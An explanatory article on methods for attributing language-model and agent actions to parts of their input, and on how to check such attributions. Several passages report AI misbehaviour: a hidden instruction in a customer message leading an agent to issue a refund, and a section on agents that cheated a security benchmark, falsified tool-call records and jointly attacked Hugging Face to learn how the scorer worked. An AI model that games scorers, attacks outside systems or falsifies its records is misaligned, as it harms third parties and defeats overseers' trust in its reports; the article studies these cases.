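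This is good evidence that the tool calculates what it should. But Shah, the paper's only author, tested it on an artificial system with just three steps and a planted cause, and reports no test on real failures. Real runs also raise a problem that the artificial system doesn't have. To calculate Shapley values, the tool sometimes has to redraw an early step while holding a later one at its recorded action. The agent might then decide to refuse the refund and issue it anyway. The value of such a coalition is based on a run that the agent would hardly ever produce.

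Separating a step's own effect from the effects of resampling later steps would require using the same random numbers in each rerun. Shah leaves this for future work because it is difficult to do once the texts diverge.

### Scoring a run without repeating it

Rerunning an agent 100 times from each of ten steps takes 1,000 partial runs, and some runs can't be repeated at all. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score the steps of a recorded run by measuring how likely they made the final action. They show the model the first part of the run, then the first two parts, and so on, and compute the log-probability of the recorded action each time:

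gain of part i = log P(action | parts 1 to i) − log P(action | parts 1 to i − 1)

A part can be a user's message, a tool result, a retrieved memory or one of the agent's own thoughts. The method takes only one forward pass per part, but it needs the model's token probabilities or an open model to stand in for it.

Suppose the refund call has a log-probability of −30 before the model sees the customer's message, −9 after the message, −9 after the lookup, and −0.1 after the decision. The gain is then 21 for the message, 0 for the lookup and 8.9 for the decision. Unlike redrawing, this method scores the message without any editing. But the call also contains the order number, which the model could hardly have guessed before reading the message. An honest enquiry about the same order would have supplied that number too, so much of the 21 may come from the order number rather than the hidden instruction.

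Qian and colleagues also want to explain actions that produce no error. In one of their examples, a customer asks only for an update on a delayed shipment, and the agent issues a refund. The refund may please the customer, and a search for errors would find nothing. Their analysis traces the refund to the agent's memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings.

Once the method has found an influential part, it scores each sentence in that part by adding two numbers. The first is how much the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is removed. The second is the action's log-probability given that sentence alone, minus the action's log-probability given the history up to and including that part. A sentence therefore scores well if removing it makes the action less likely and the action is still likely given that sentence alone.

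The researchers designed eight test runs, all by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The method's top-ranked sentence was correct in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. Those percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference is only two cases. The test measures agreement with people who read the transcripts. Nobody reran the agents without the marked sentences to see whether they would have acted differently.

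### Asking a model to read the transcript

A simpler method is to give the transcript to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. This requires no reruns or token probabilities, but the results have been poor. According to Shah, the best methods on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for identifying which agent and step caused a run to fail, found the correct step only about 14% of the time.

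*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Its system uses a single model call to work backwards from the agent's final answer to the earliest step that explains the user's complaint. It found the correct step in 72.7% of 60 runs. The two tests are too different for this to show that models have become five times better at the task. The 60 runs were synthetic, had at most 16 steps, and contained faults the researchers chose from six categories. The model also received the user's correction, which described what had gone wrong, and the agent's reasoning often named the document it was relying on. If an agent writes that it is following the company's refund policy and the policy is out of date, a reader can easily find the fault. The refund example with the hidden instruction is harder, because the agent may never mention that instruction.

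### How accuracy falls with distance

Causes are harder to find when they lie further back in a run. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,351 runs in which agents completed a task, did something unsafe or refused a request. Each run has labels for the behaviour to be explained and one main cause, such as a user's instruction, a tool result or an entry in the agent's memory.

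Language models did most of the labelling. One proposed the labels, a program checked simple requirements such as whether the cause came before the behaviour, and another model reviewed the content. Labels that failed went back to a model for correction. The paper mentions human review in its list of contributions, but the procedure it describes includes neither human review nor rerunning the agents without the supposed cause. Accuracy on this benchmark therefore means agreement with a model's reading of the transcript. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

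They tested leave-one-out and a version of the incremental method from Qian and colleagues. These are the percentages of runs in which each method ranked the labelled cause first:

| Behaviour | Method | Cause one step back | Cause two or more steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed task | Incremental | 100% | 47% |
| Completed task | Leave-one-out | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | Incremental | 41% | 30% |
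| Unsafe action | Leave-one-out | 85% | 37% |
| Refusal | Incremental | 18% | 13% |
| Refusal | Leave-one-out | 95% | 45% |

The two perfect scores mean little, because those runs typically had only two candidates, the system's instructions and the user's request. But accuracy also fell with distance in every other row. Part of the fall is unavoidable, since there are usually more steps to choose from when the cause is further back.

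The results look weaker when compared with a simple rule that always picks the previous step as the cause. That rule would be right 38% of the time, because the labelled cause came immediately before the behaviour in 511 of the 1,349 runs that the researchers scored. The incremental method was right 37% of the time and leave-one-out 54%.

Leave-one-out probably has trouble with distant causes because it keeps the steps in between. If we remove the customer's message from the refund run but keep the decision, the refund call is still very likely, so the message gets a score near zero. Another result fits this explanation. For some unsafe actions, Chen and colleagues also labelled the steps that spread the manipulation and the later steps that carried out the action. On average, leave-one-out's three highest-ranked steps included 64% to 90% of the later steps, depending on the source of the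 runs, but only 21% to 29% of the steps that spread the manipulation.

The benchmark doesn't show how accuracy changes over very long distances. It reports only two groups, and the distance between cause and behaviour averaged two to four steps, with a maximum of 23.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then gave outside investigators access to its records for six days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, presents their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

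METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Agents wrote in these records that information about the scorer would help them and others pass tasks they believed were impossible.

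The circumstances also support this reading. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, but the agents' false belief can still explain what they did. One agent that coordinated much of the earlier cheating seemed to lose interest in the attack when it turned up nothing relevant, although METR notes that this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

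All of this evidence comes from reading records. A direct test would be to restore the context of agents that were about to join, tell some of them that nobody would check their transcripts, and see whether fewer took part. METR could not do this for the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Rerunning a single agent would not have been enough anyway, because the agents were reacting to one another's messages.

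METR calls its answers preliminary. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to read and summarise them. This model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The records also covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and in about 7% of the transcripts agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls. All the falsified calls that METR found were small tests, and the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

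The stated motive is more convincing for the agents that began the attack than for those that joined later. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, most of them quickly. METR attributes this partly to the agents' general tendency to help their peers. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could also explain why they followed requests from the board. METR did not investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope. The transcripts alone probably couldn't settle the question, because an agent that joined out of a trained habit of cooperating might still write that it joined to learn about the scorer.

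## Checking whether an attribution is correct

Suppose an attribution method ranks the ten sentences of the job application and puts the nursing degree first. Researchers can't check the ranking against the true influence of each sentence, because nobody knows the true influences. An analyst can measure the effect of any single deletion by sampling, but the application has 1,024 possible combinations of sentences, and no list of ten numbers can describe them all. This is why leave-one-out and Shapley values can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Researchers therefore check attributions indirectly, by removing the parts that a method ranks highest, planting a cause to see whether the method finds it, repeating the attribution, or asking people whether the result makes sense.

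### Removing the highest-ranked parts

Most published tests remove parts of the prompt and measure how likely the recorded answer still is. In this invented example, the recorded answer is the single word "interview". An attribution method has scored the degree 0.5, the work experience 0.3 and the food bank 0.1, and the other seven sentences of the prompt are always kept.

| Which of the three sentences remain | Sum of their scores | Probability of "interview" |
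|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 | 70% |
| Degree and experience | 0.8 | 62% |
| Degree and food bank | 0.6 | 48% |
| Experience and food bank | 0.4 | 50% |
| Food bank | 0.1 | 25% |

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the answer's probability when the analyst removes the top-ranked parts. For the top two it is 70 − 25 = 45 points, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the analyst keeps only the top-ranked parts. Here it is 70 − 62 = 8 points, and a smaller fall is better. The top-k log-probability drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, which for k = 2 gives log(0.70 / 0.25) ≈ 1.03. A deletion curve shows the probability as the analyst removes the parts one by one in ranked order, here 70%, 50% and 25%. An insertion curve starts with none of the parts and adds them back.

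The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores instead of only the top ones. The analyst draws random ablations, predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, and calculates the rank correlation between predictions and results. In the last four rows of the table, the predictions rank the ablations 1, 2, 3, 4 and the probabilities rank them 1, 3, 2, 4. With d as the difference between an ablation's two ranks and n as the number of ablations, the score is

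1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8

The method loses points because it ranks the degree above the experience, although removing the experience does slightly more damage.

These tests are partly circular, because they favour methods that estimate the effect of removing text. Exact leave-one-out gives its highest score to the sentence whose removal lowers the answer's log-probability most, so no method can have a larger top-1 drop. The linear datamodeling score similarly favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to random ablations. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared four methods on three models and three datasets. ContextCite had the best linear datamodeling score in all nine combinations, and AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had the largest top-1 drop in six. In the other three, ContextCite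 had a larger drop than AttriBoT. Exact leave-one-out on the same units of text would have had at least as large a drop as ContextCite, so either AttriBoT's approximations made it less accurate there or the two methods divided the text differently.

Circularity does no harm if the employer wants to know what happens when somebody deletes a sentence, since the test measures that. But a good result is then not independent evidence for the method, and a search can easily produce one. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that every test of this kind can be used to search for the explanation that scores best on it. The paper demonstrates this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, where the search roughly matched or beat established methods such as LIME, a forerunner of ContextCite that also fits a linear surrogate.

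A random search can beat an attribution method on a sufficiency test. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, drew random sets of words from each text and kept the set with the best sufficiency. This search beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons with the same computing budget, typically 1,000 passes through the model. The experiments used BERT, a small text classifier by today's standards, but the weakness is in the sufficiency test and would affect any model.

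### When the shortened prompt is unlike normal text

In the main experiments by Hase and colleagues, ordinary classifiers were more confident when given only the words that random search kept than when given the full text. The difference was 17 percentage points on questions about clinical trials. Some of it may come from removing irrelevant text, which can distract a model. But a model can also react strongly to a fragment because its training data contained nothing like it.

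Removing the words still caused the change in confidence. Hase and colleagues object that people take a score to show what the model has learned about a word. The model's reaction to an unfamiliar input, however, depends partly on chance factors such as its random initial weights. In their example, a classifier learns whether single words are positive or negative. To score a word, the analyst replaces it with a special mask token. The classifier has never seen this token, so every score is a comparison with an arbitrary answer.

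They also compared five ways of removing words, using the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the result was to the model. Hiding words from the model's attention or replacing them with a mask token lowered accuracy the least. Deleting them was up to 5 points worse than the best method, and setting their embeddings to zero was up to 10 points worse. Averaging over likely replacements often lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, even though the replacements should read naturally. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unnatural a text is, because a natural replacement can also change the meaning, for example from "good" to "bad", and then the model should change its answer.

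Their remedy was to train the classifiers on shortened texts as well as full ones. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average, but it lowered the comprehensiveness of the sets found by random search by as much as 24 points, so unfamiliar inputs probably accounted for much of the ordinary classifiers' scores. An employer can't retrain a hosted model, and an attribution for a retrained model would describe a different model anyway. A more practical precaution is to remove whole sentences, read a few of the shortened applications, and check whether the ranking stays the same when neutral sentences replace the removed ones.

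Some newer tests keep or blank out each word at random, with a probability given by its score, instead of deleting the top-ranked words. Soft sufficiency measures how little the output changes when a word's score is its chance of staying, and soft comprehensiveness measures how much it changes when the score is its chance of removal. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these tests favour methods that give high scores on average. In the extreme case, a method that gives every word a score of 1 leaves the whole text in place for soft sufficiency and removes all of it for soft comprehensiveness. It gets 1 on both tests without distinguishing between words.

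The problem also occurs in practice. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while three common gradient methods kept 18 to 21. The random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.087 to 0.089 for the gradient methods.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that their average reaches the same target for every method. For example, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.64 and 0.04, which lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.34. After the correction, all eight methods beat random scores on average sufficiency for both models tested. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight methods for one model and two for the other. In the case the paper plots in detail, methods beat random scores only when the target was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the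 task needs a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. They also acknowledge that text with blanked-out words may still be unlike anything the model normally reads.

Rankings made before the correction need rechecking. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adds small amounts of random noise to each word's embedding, and reports that it is more faithful than nine others. The paper measures faithfulness by adding the two uncorrected soft scores, so part of the method's lead may come from the size of its attribution scores.

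### Planting a known cause

An analyst who doesn't know the true cause of a model's answers can build a system in which the cause is known, as in the artificial three-step test of Causal Agent Replay. However, it is hard to be sure that the system works as intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the answer. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An analyst who assumed that it used both would have marked a correct attribution as wrong for leaving out the centre.

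Researchers set a network's weights by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours, then tested attribution methods on it. Integrated gradients, which compares an image with a baseline image that stands for missing information, passed when the baseline had the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when the baseline was black. DeepSHAP, a common approximation to Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that supported an answer with those that counted against it.

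Zhang and colleagues stress that failure on a known network shows a method is unreliable, but a method that passes may still fail on other networks. Their networks also processed images and lacked the attention layers that language models use.

The same set-up can be used to check removal tests. One version of the network ignored colours it was not built to recognise. In another, those colours caused erratic outputs, much as unfamiliar inputs can in a trained model. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by their insertion curves and compared that ranking with the one based on the known answer. The correlation was 0.42 in the first version and 0.02 in the second. For deletion curves, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The comparison covered only a few methods, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that unfamiliar inputs can make a removal test nearly useless.

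Planting text in a language model's prompt is easier than setting its weights. An analyst can add a hidden instruction, an invented fact or a hint, and check whether the attribution finds it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses this approach to test models' reports of what information they used. A model receives a question with a piece of outside information that points to an answer. It answers, then lists the information it relied on. The paper compares this list with the measured influence and counts two kinds of error. An omission is influential information that the model leaves out, and a false attribution is information that the model lists although it had no influence. Both counts are needed because a model that always lists everything omits nothing but has a false-attribution rate of 100%. Its balanced accuracy, one minus the average of the two error rates, is 50%.

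The analyst has to confirm with many runs that a planted text has an effect. Even then, finding it is often weak evidence that a method works on ordinary prompts, because most plants are much stronger than ordinary influences. The hidden instructions found with ContextCite had determined the whole answer. In a job application, several sentences may each shift the interview rate by only a few points, and these influences are much harder to trace. A better test for the employer would plant one sentence that lowers the interview rate by about ten points, one that leaves it unchanged, and a pair that state the same influential fact. The analyst can confirm these effects beforehand with several hundred runs. The method should then rank the first sentence well above the one with no effect and attribute some influence to the pair. Repeating this in twenty applications would show how often the method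 succeeds with influences of a realistic size.

### Repeating the attribution

An attribution is of little use if it changes each time the analyst repeats the procedure. To test for this, the analyst has to repeat all of it, with new random ablations, new samples and, if the method scores a recorded answer, another recorded answer. Scoring the same answer twice under the same ablations shows only that the software is consistent. A repeatable method can still be wrong. For example, ranking the sentences by their position in the application gives the same result every time, but the ranking doesn't depend on the model at all.

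Stability from one model to another is not always desirable either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. If a degree and a licence nearly always occur together, one model may rely on the degree and another on the licence, so a faithful ranking has to differ between them. The employer should therefore expect some attributions to change when a provider updates its model, even if the recommendations stay just as good.

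As mentioned earlier with ContextCite, a passage can get a low score because the model has already learned its content. To study this problem, Trinh and colleagues built WMDP-Cyber++, a benchmark of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Each question comes with six relevant passages, three from texts on which they then trained the model and three from texts they kept out of that training. GPT-4o selected the passages and smoothed them into a single document.

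One study judged each method by whether the model answered correctly, instead of by the probability of a recorded answer. Suppose the untrained model is right 50% of the time without the document, 70% with all of it, 60% with only the top-ranked passages, and 65% with everything except those passages. The top passages then provide (60 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 50% of the document's benefit, and removing them eliminates (70 − 65) / (70 − 50) = 25% of it. The overall score is the geometric mean of these two percentages, √(0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.35. The percentages can differ a lot when passages repeat one another. For the largest model, the three passages that a method called TracLLM ranked highest provided the whole benefit, but removing them eliminated only 44% of it.

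Trinh and colleagues then compared each method's rankings before and after the training. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top ranks, the agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56. A method could rank passages consistently and still attribute answers poorly. When the test used only the top-ranked passage and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TokenShapley, which is based on Shapley values, had the most consistent rankings of the four methods but the worst score for finding useful passages, 0.16. TracLLM had the best score, 0.61, but tied for the least consistent rankings.

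The scores were also tested as a way to tell which passages came from the training texts. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The low consistency is harder to interpret. Trinh and colleagues consider it a fault when a passage loses credit after the model has learned its contents, since the passage still supports the answer. But as an account of what caused the output, the change may be correct, because the trained model no longer needs the passage. The near-chance result also has other possible explanations. None of the methods was designed to identify sources, so the researchers had to add their own rule for turning scores into labels, and the labels recorded where a passage came from, which may differ from what the model had learned. The safest conclusion is that a low score alone can't show that a passage is irrelevant. If the model still answers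 correctly without the passages, prior knowledge is a likely explanation.

### Agreement with people

Researchers sometimes ask people to judge an attribution, or compare it with words and sentences that people have marked as important. This tests plausibility, which is whether the explanation looks reasonable. If a model rejects an applicant because of her name, a correct attribution will rank the name first, and it won't match what a recruiter marked if the recruiter chose her qualifications. An attribution that highlights the qualifications would score higher, even though it hides the reason for the rejection.

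Human judgement is still useful for finding mistakes in an analysis. If an attribution gives most of the credit to a full stop, the analyst should look for an error. But the full stop may really have that much influence on the model's answers, and only an experiment on the model can show whether it does.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues replace the people with a language model. In their answerability test, a judge model, Llama with 70 billion parameters, receives the half of the words that an attribution ranked highest and predicts the original model's next word. For one of their prompts, "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", the answer is "basketball". The judge could probably predict this from the name alone, because it learned about LeBron James in training. The test therefore shows that the selected words are enough for the judge, but the original model may have used other words.

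### How randomness limits any check

Even a perfect method can look mediocre when both its scores and the measurements used to check them are noisy. Reliability is the share of the variation in a list of measurements that comes from real differences rather than chance. If the errors in the two lists are independent, the highest correlation to expect is

ceiling = √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the reference)

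With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the correlation between the two lists can be at most √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63. Noise adds variation to each list that the other doesn't share, which lowers the correlation even when the method makes no systematic mistake.

The following values are realistic for the job application. Suppose the true effects of deleting each of the ten sentences have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With an interview rate near 70%, 84 runs of each edited prompt measure its rate with a standard error of 5 points. Real differences and chance then contribute equally to the variance of the measured effects, so the reliability is 0.5. With 336 runs, the standard error is 2.5 points and the reliability is 25 / (25 + 6.25) = 0.8. Errors in the original prompt's rate don't affect these reliabilities, because they shift all ten effects by the same amount. If the analyst compares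 scores from 84 runs per prompt with a reference from 336, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.6.

An analyst can estimate the ceiling without knowing the true effects:

1. Carry out the whole attribution twice with fresh randomness and calculate the correlation between the two lists of scores. This is the reliability of the scores.
2. Do the same for the reference measurements.
3. Multiply the two reliabilities and take the square root.
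4. Compare the method's correlation with this ceiling instead of with 1.

If there is only one set of runs, the analyst can split it at random into two halves. Each half is noisier than the whole, so the correlation r between them understates the reliability of the full set, which the formula 2r / (1 + r) estimates. If the halves correlate at 0.67, the reliability of the full set is about 0.80.

The method's scores and the reference scores must come from separate runs. If both come from the same runs, a sentence that got many rejections by chance will look important in both lists, and the correlation can exceed the ceiling. Scores calculated from log-probabilities have almost no sampling noise for one recorded answer, but they may change when the analyst scores a different answer. If the employer cares about the model's answers in general, that variation also counts as noise.

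Ten sentences are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. When the measured correlation is 0.63, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.90. The analyst should therefore estimate both the correlation and the ceiling from many applications.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

More runs can't help if the scores don't contain the information the analyst wants. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that this can happen with a large class of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values.

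The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, which is the efficiency property of Shapley values. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution. The proof also assumes that the feature can take many values around the one being explained, that the baseline includes values further away, and that the model could be any member of a flexible class, such as the class of ordinary neural networks.

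A simple example shows the problem. An applicant has eight years of experience, and the baseline is an applicant with none. These are the interview rates of two models that look only at experience:

| Years of experience | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | 68% | 72% |
| 8 | 70% | 70% |
| 9 | 72% | 68% |

Any complete method gives experience a score of 70 − 40 = 30 points for both models. But another year would help the applicant with model A and hurt her with model B, perhaps because B treats her as overqualified. The score depends on how the model behaves at zero years, far from the change she is considering. A third model could match A between seven and nine years but have a rate of 70% at zero. Experience would then score zero, although an extra year would still help her.

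Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any pattern of behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model in the class has both. A test that uses only the score and has to work for every model in the class therefore can't do better than guessing. In the worst case, its chance of detecting a pattern that is present and its chance of correctly reporting that the pattern is absent add up to at most 100%, which is the total for a coin toss.

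Worst cases may be rare, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They used SHAP and integrated gradients to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. In almost all cases, the predictions were about as accurate as guessing. Simpler methods that use only the network's behaviour near the example, such as gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but no better on the images.

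Some attribution is still possible under the theorem, which doesn't cover linear models, where the methods work, or questions about extremely small changes, which gradients can answer. Most importantly, a researcher can still change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many evaluations this takes when the output can't change faster than the feature does. For a single feature that changes by up to 5%, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1% after five evaluations. For ten features changing together, they estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. These figures assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model's answers vary, so each evaluation of an interview rate takes many runs.

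The theorem may not cover deleting a whole sentence, because it needs a range of values and a sentence is either present or absent. It applies more naturally to changes within a sentence, such as a different number of years. But Shapley values cause a similar problem with deletions, because equal scores can hide very different effects of deleting one sentence, as in the earlier table of sentence pairs. Both problems can be addressed by deciding which change matters and testing it directly.

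### A checklist for a published attribution

1. Do the researchers state whether the result concerns the interview rate, one recorded answer or the outcome of one run? They should also give the model version and temperature.
2. How did they remove text, and what did they put in its place? Look for an example of a shortened prompt, and for a second kind of removal that gives a similar ranking.
3. Did they remove related parts together? Without this, a score of zero may only mean that another sentence repeats the fact or that the model already knew it.
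4. How large is the uncertainty? There should be an interval for each score, based on fresh runs with different seeds, and a correction if the researchers tested many parts.
5. Does the method beat random scores and a simple rule, such as ranking sentences by length or position? All of them should remove the same amount of text and use the same computing budget.
6. Is the test independent of the method? At a minimum, the researchers should use new ablations and new runs, and they should not present a high score on the quantity that the method optimises as separate evidence.
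7. If they planted a cause, was it about as strong as the influences they claim to find? They should also report how often the method picked out an inert sentence.
8. If they report a correlation, how high could it have been? A value of 0.5 is good when the ceiling is 0.6 and poor when it is 0.95.
9. Did they study the model in question or an open stand-in? Results from a stand-in need confirmation on the model itself.
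10. Did anybody test the conclusion directly? If the attribution implies that removing the volunteer work would cost the applicant interviews, the researchers should have removed it, sampled new answers and compared the change with that of a control edit.

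## Why more capable models are harder to check

Several items on this checklist are difficult to satisfy for the most capable models, but only some of the obstacles result from the models' greater abilities. Longer runs are one example, and they would remain an obstacle even if analysts had full access. But when a company hides a model's token probabilities, it makes attribution harder without making the model more capable, and it could reverse that decision.

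### What providers withhold

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells users to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable generally available model, always reasons, as does the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, and the guide doesn't rule out the settings in that mode. But an analyst who turned reasoning off would learn how the model answers without it, and a sentence in the prompt may matter more or less when the model reasons first.

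The reasoning may also be unreadable. When customers choose not to have their data stored, OpenAI returns GPT-5.6's reasoning encrypted. An application can send it back with the next request but can't read or edit it.

These limits rule out scoring a recorded answer, inferring the noise behind it, and resampling from a chosen sentence of the reasoning. Losing the temperature setting matters less, because the employer wants to know about the answers the service actually gives. The employer can still compare interview rates and calculate Shapley values from them.

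Access to log-probabilities differs between providers and between model versions. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) report in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the Claude and GPT-5 families don't expose them, whereas the services they used for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite returned them for the 19 most likely tokens. It therefore helps to check the current documentation before choosing a method.

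Making a model more capable doesn't require a company to withhold any of this. Every model computes token probabilities, whether or not the company shares them. The employer can avoid all these limits by using an open-weight model, if one is good enough for screening applications.

### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

Using an open stand-in for a closed model assumes that both rely on the same parts of the prompt. Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, measured how far this holds. They compared eleven models: four from the Llama family, four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 short passages, each with a true-or-false question. For every prompt they calculated

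log-odds = log P(true) − log P(false)

They then removed one sentence at a time, including the instructions and the question, and recorded the change in the log-odds. This gave 27,516 removal effects per model. For each pair of models they calculated r², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line prediction from the other's would account for. These are the medians over all pairs, except that the last two rows use attention weights from the five models the team ran itself:

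| Comparison between two models | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | 0.718 |
| Effects of removing sentences | 0.451 |
| Effects of removing single words | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| One model's attention and the other's removal effects | 0.002 |

When one of those five models stood in for a hosted one, the median for removing sentences was 0.404, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. In AttriBoT, small Llama models agreed much more closely with a large one, but on an easier task. On BoolQ, models from the same family agreed only slightly more than models from different families, with medians of 0.489 and 0.439.

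Random variation can't explain the low agreement. The researchers ran every model five times and calculated that r² could have reached at least 0.913 even for the noisiest pair. The agreement that remains isn't due to chance either. When the researchers shuffled the removal effects among comparable passage sentences, the median agreement fell to 0.017, from 0.404 when the same sentences were correctly paired.

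Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models often give the same answer for different reasons. Comparing the correlations of 0.718 for log-odds and 0.451 for removal effects exaggerates this, as their further tests show. The log-odds of two competent models fall into two clusters, one for true statements and one for false ones, and this alone produces a high correlation. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the median correlation was 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for removal effects. Among those that both models also answered correctly, it was 0.214 for log-odds and 0.559 for removal effects. The contrast between answers and reasons is therefore weaker than it first appears, but agreement on removal effects is still low, and that is what matters when one model stands in for another.

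The attention result gives reason to doubt that similar internal values are a sign that two models work alike. The 0.002 is partly due to the fact that attention weights are never negative, while removing a sentence can push the answer either way. When the researchers ignored the direction of the effects, average attention accounted for about 20% of the variation in their size, or 14% among passage sentences.

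A stand-in model works much better on some prompts than on others. In the third of prompts where the answer from Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model depended most on a single passage sentence, the same sentence was most influential for both Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time. On the remaining prompts, they agreed 47% of the time. For the first group, guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time. An analyst can identify these prompts from the stand-in alone, though Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help find them.

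Qwen, the stand-in, was least useful for explaining mistakes. When a hosted model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the same sentence was most influential for both in only 40% to 49% of cases, even on the favourable prompts. Similarly, if an employer suspects that the closed model rejected a candidate unfairly, and the open model would have invited her, the open model may not show which sentence most influenced the rejection.

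In a harder test, where models judge whether one statement follows from another, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the passage. They tried ten alternative system prompts and measured how each shifted the answers. The average r² between two models' shifts was 0.092, so a stand-in model is of very little use for predicting how new instructions would affect a closed model.

In all these classification tests, the models chose from a few fixed labels without writing out any reasoning. Deciding whether to interview or reject an applicant is also a choice between fixed labels, but it draws on several sentences, whereas a BoolQ passage often states the answer in one. Agreement may therefore be lower for job applications, and the study didn't measure it for free text.

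Hosted models also changed during the study. Gemini gave identical results in all five repeats, but its removal effects correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier. Reports of findings about hosted models therefore need to include the date as well as the model name.

### When the model is nearly certain

Chlenski and colleagues found that larger Qwen models separated the true statements from the false ones by a wider margin, but only in the versions trained to follow instructions. Without that training, the log-odds were near zero at every size, so the certainty came from the combination of size and training. The magnitude of the log-odds stayed below 10 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters but exceeded 30 for GPT-4.1.

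Certainty makes influence harder to find by sampling. Suppose that deleting a sentence always lowers the log-odds of an interview by one. The effect on the interview rate, and the number of runs needed to detect it with the usual settings, depend on where the rate starts:

| Interview rate before | Interview rate after | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 46% | 66 |
| 99% | 97.3% | about 1,000 |
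| 99.9% | 99.7% | about 10,000 |

Log-probabilities would reveal the shift immediately, but many services don't provide them, and those that provide some may not provide enough. When a hosted model was nearly certain of one label, the other label was often not among the 19 most likely tokens, so the researchers couldn't calculate the log-odds. For GPT-4.1, this affected the 15% of removals where the model was most confident.

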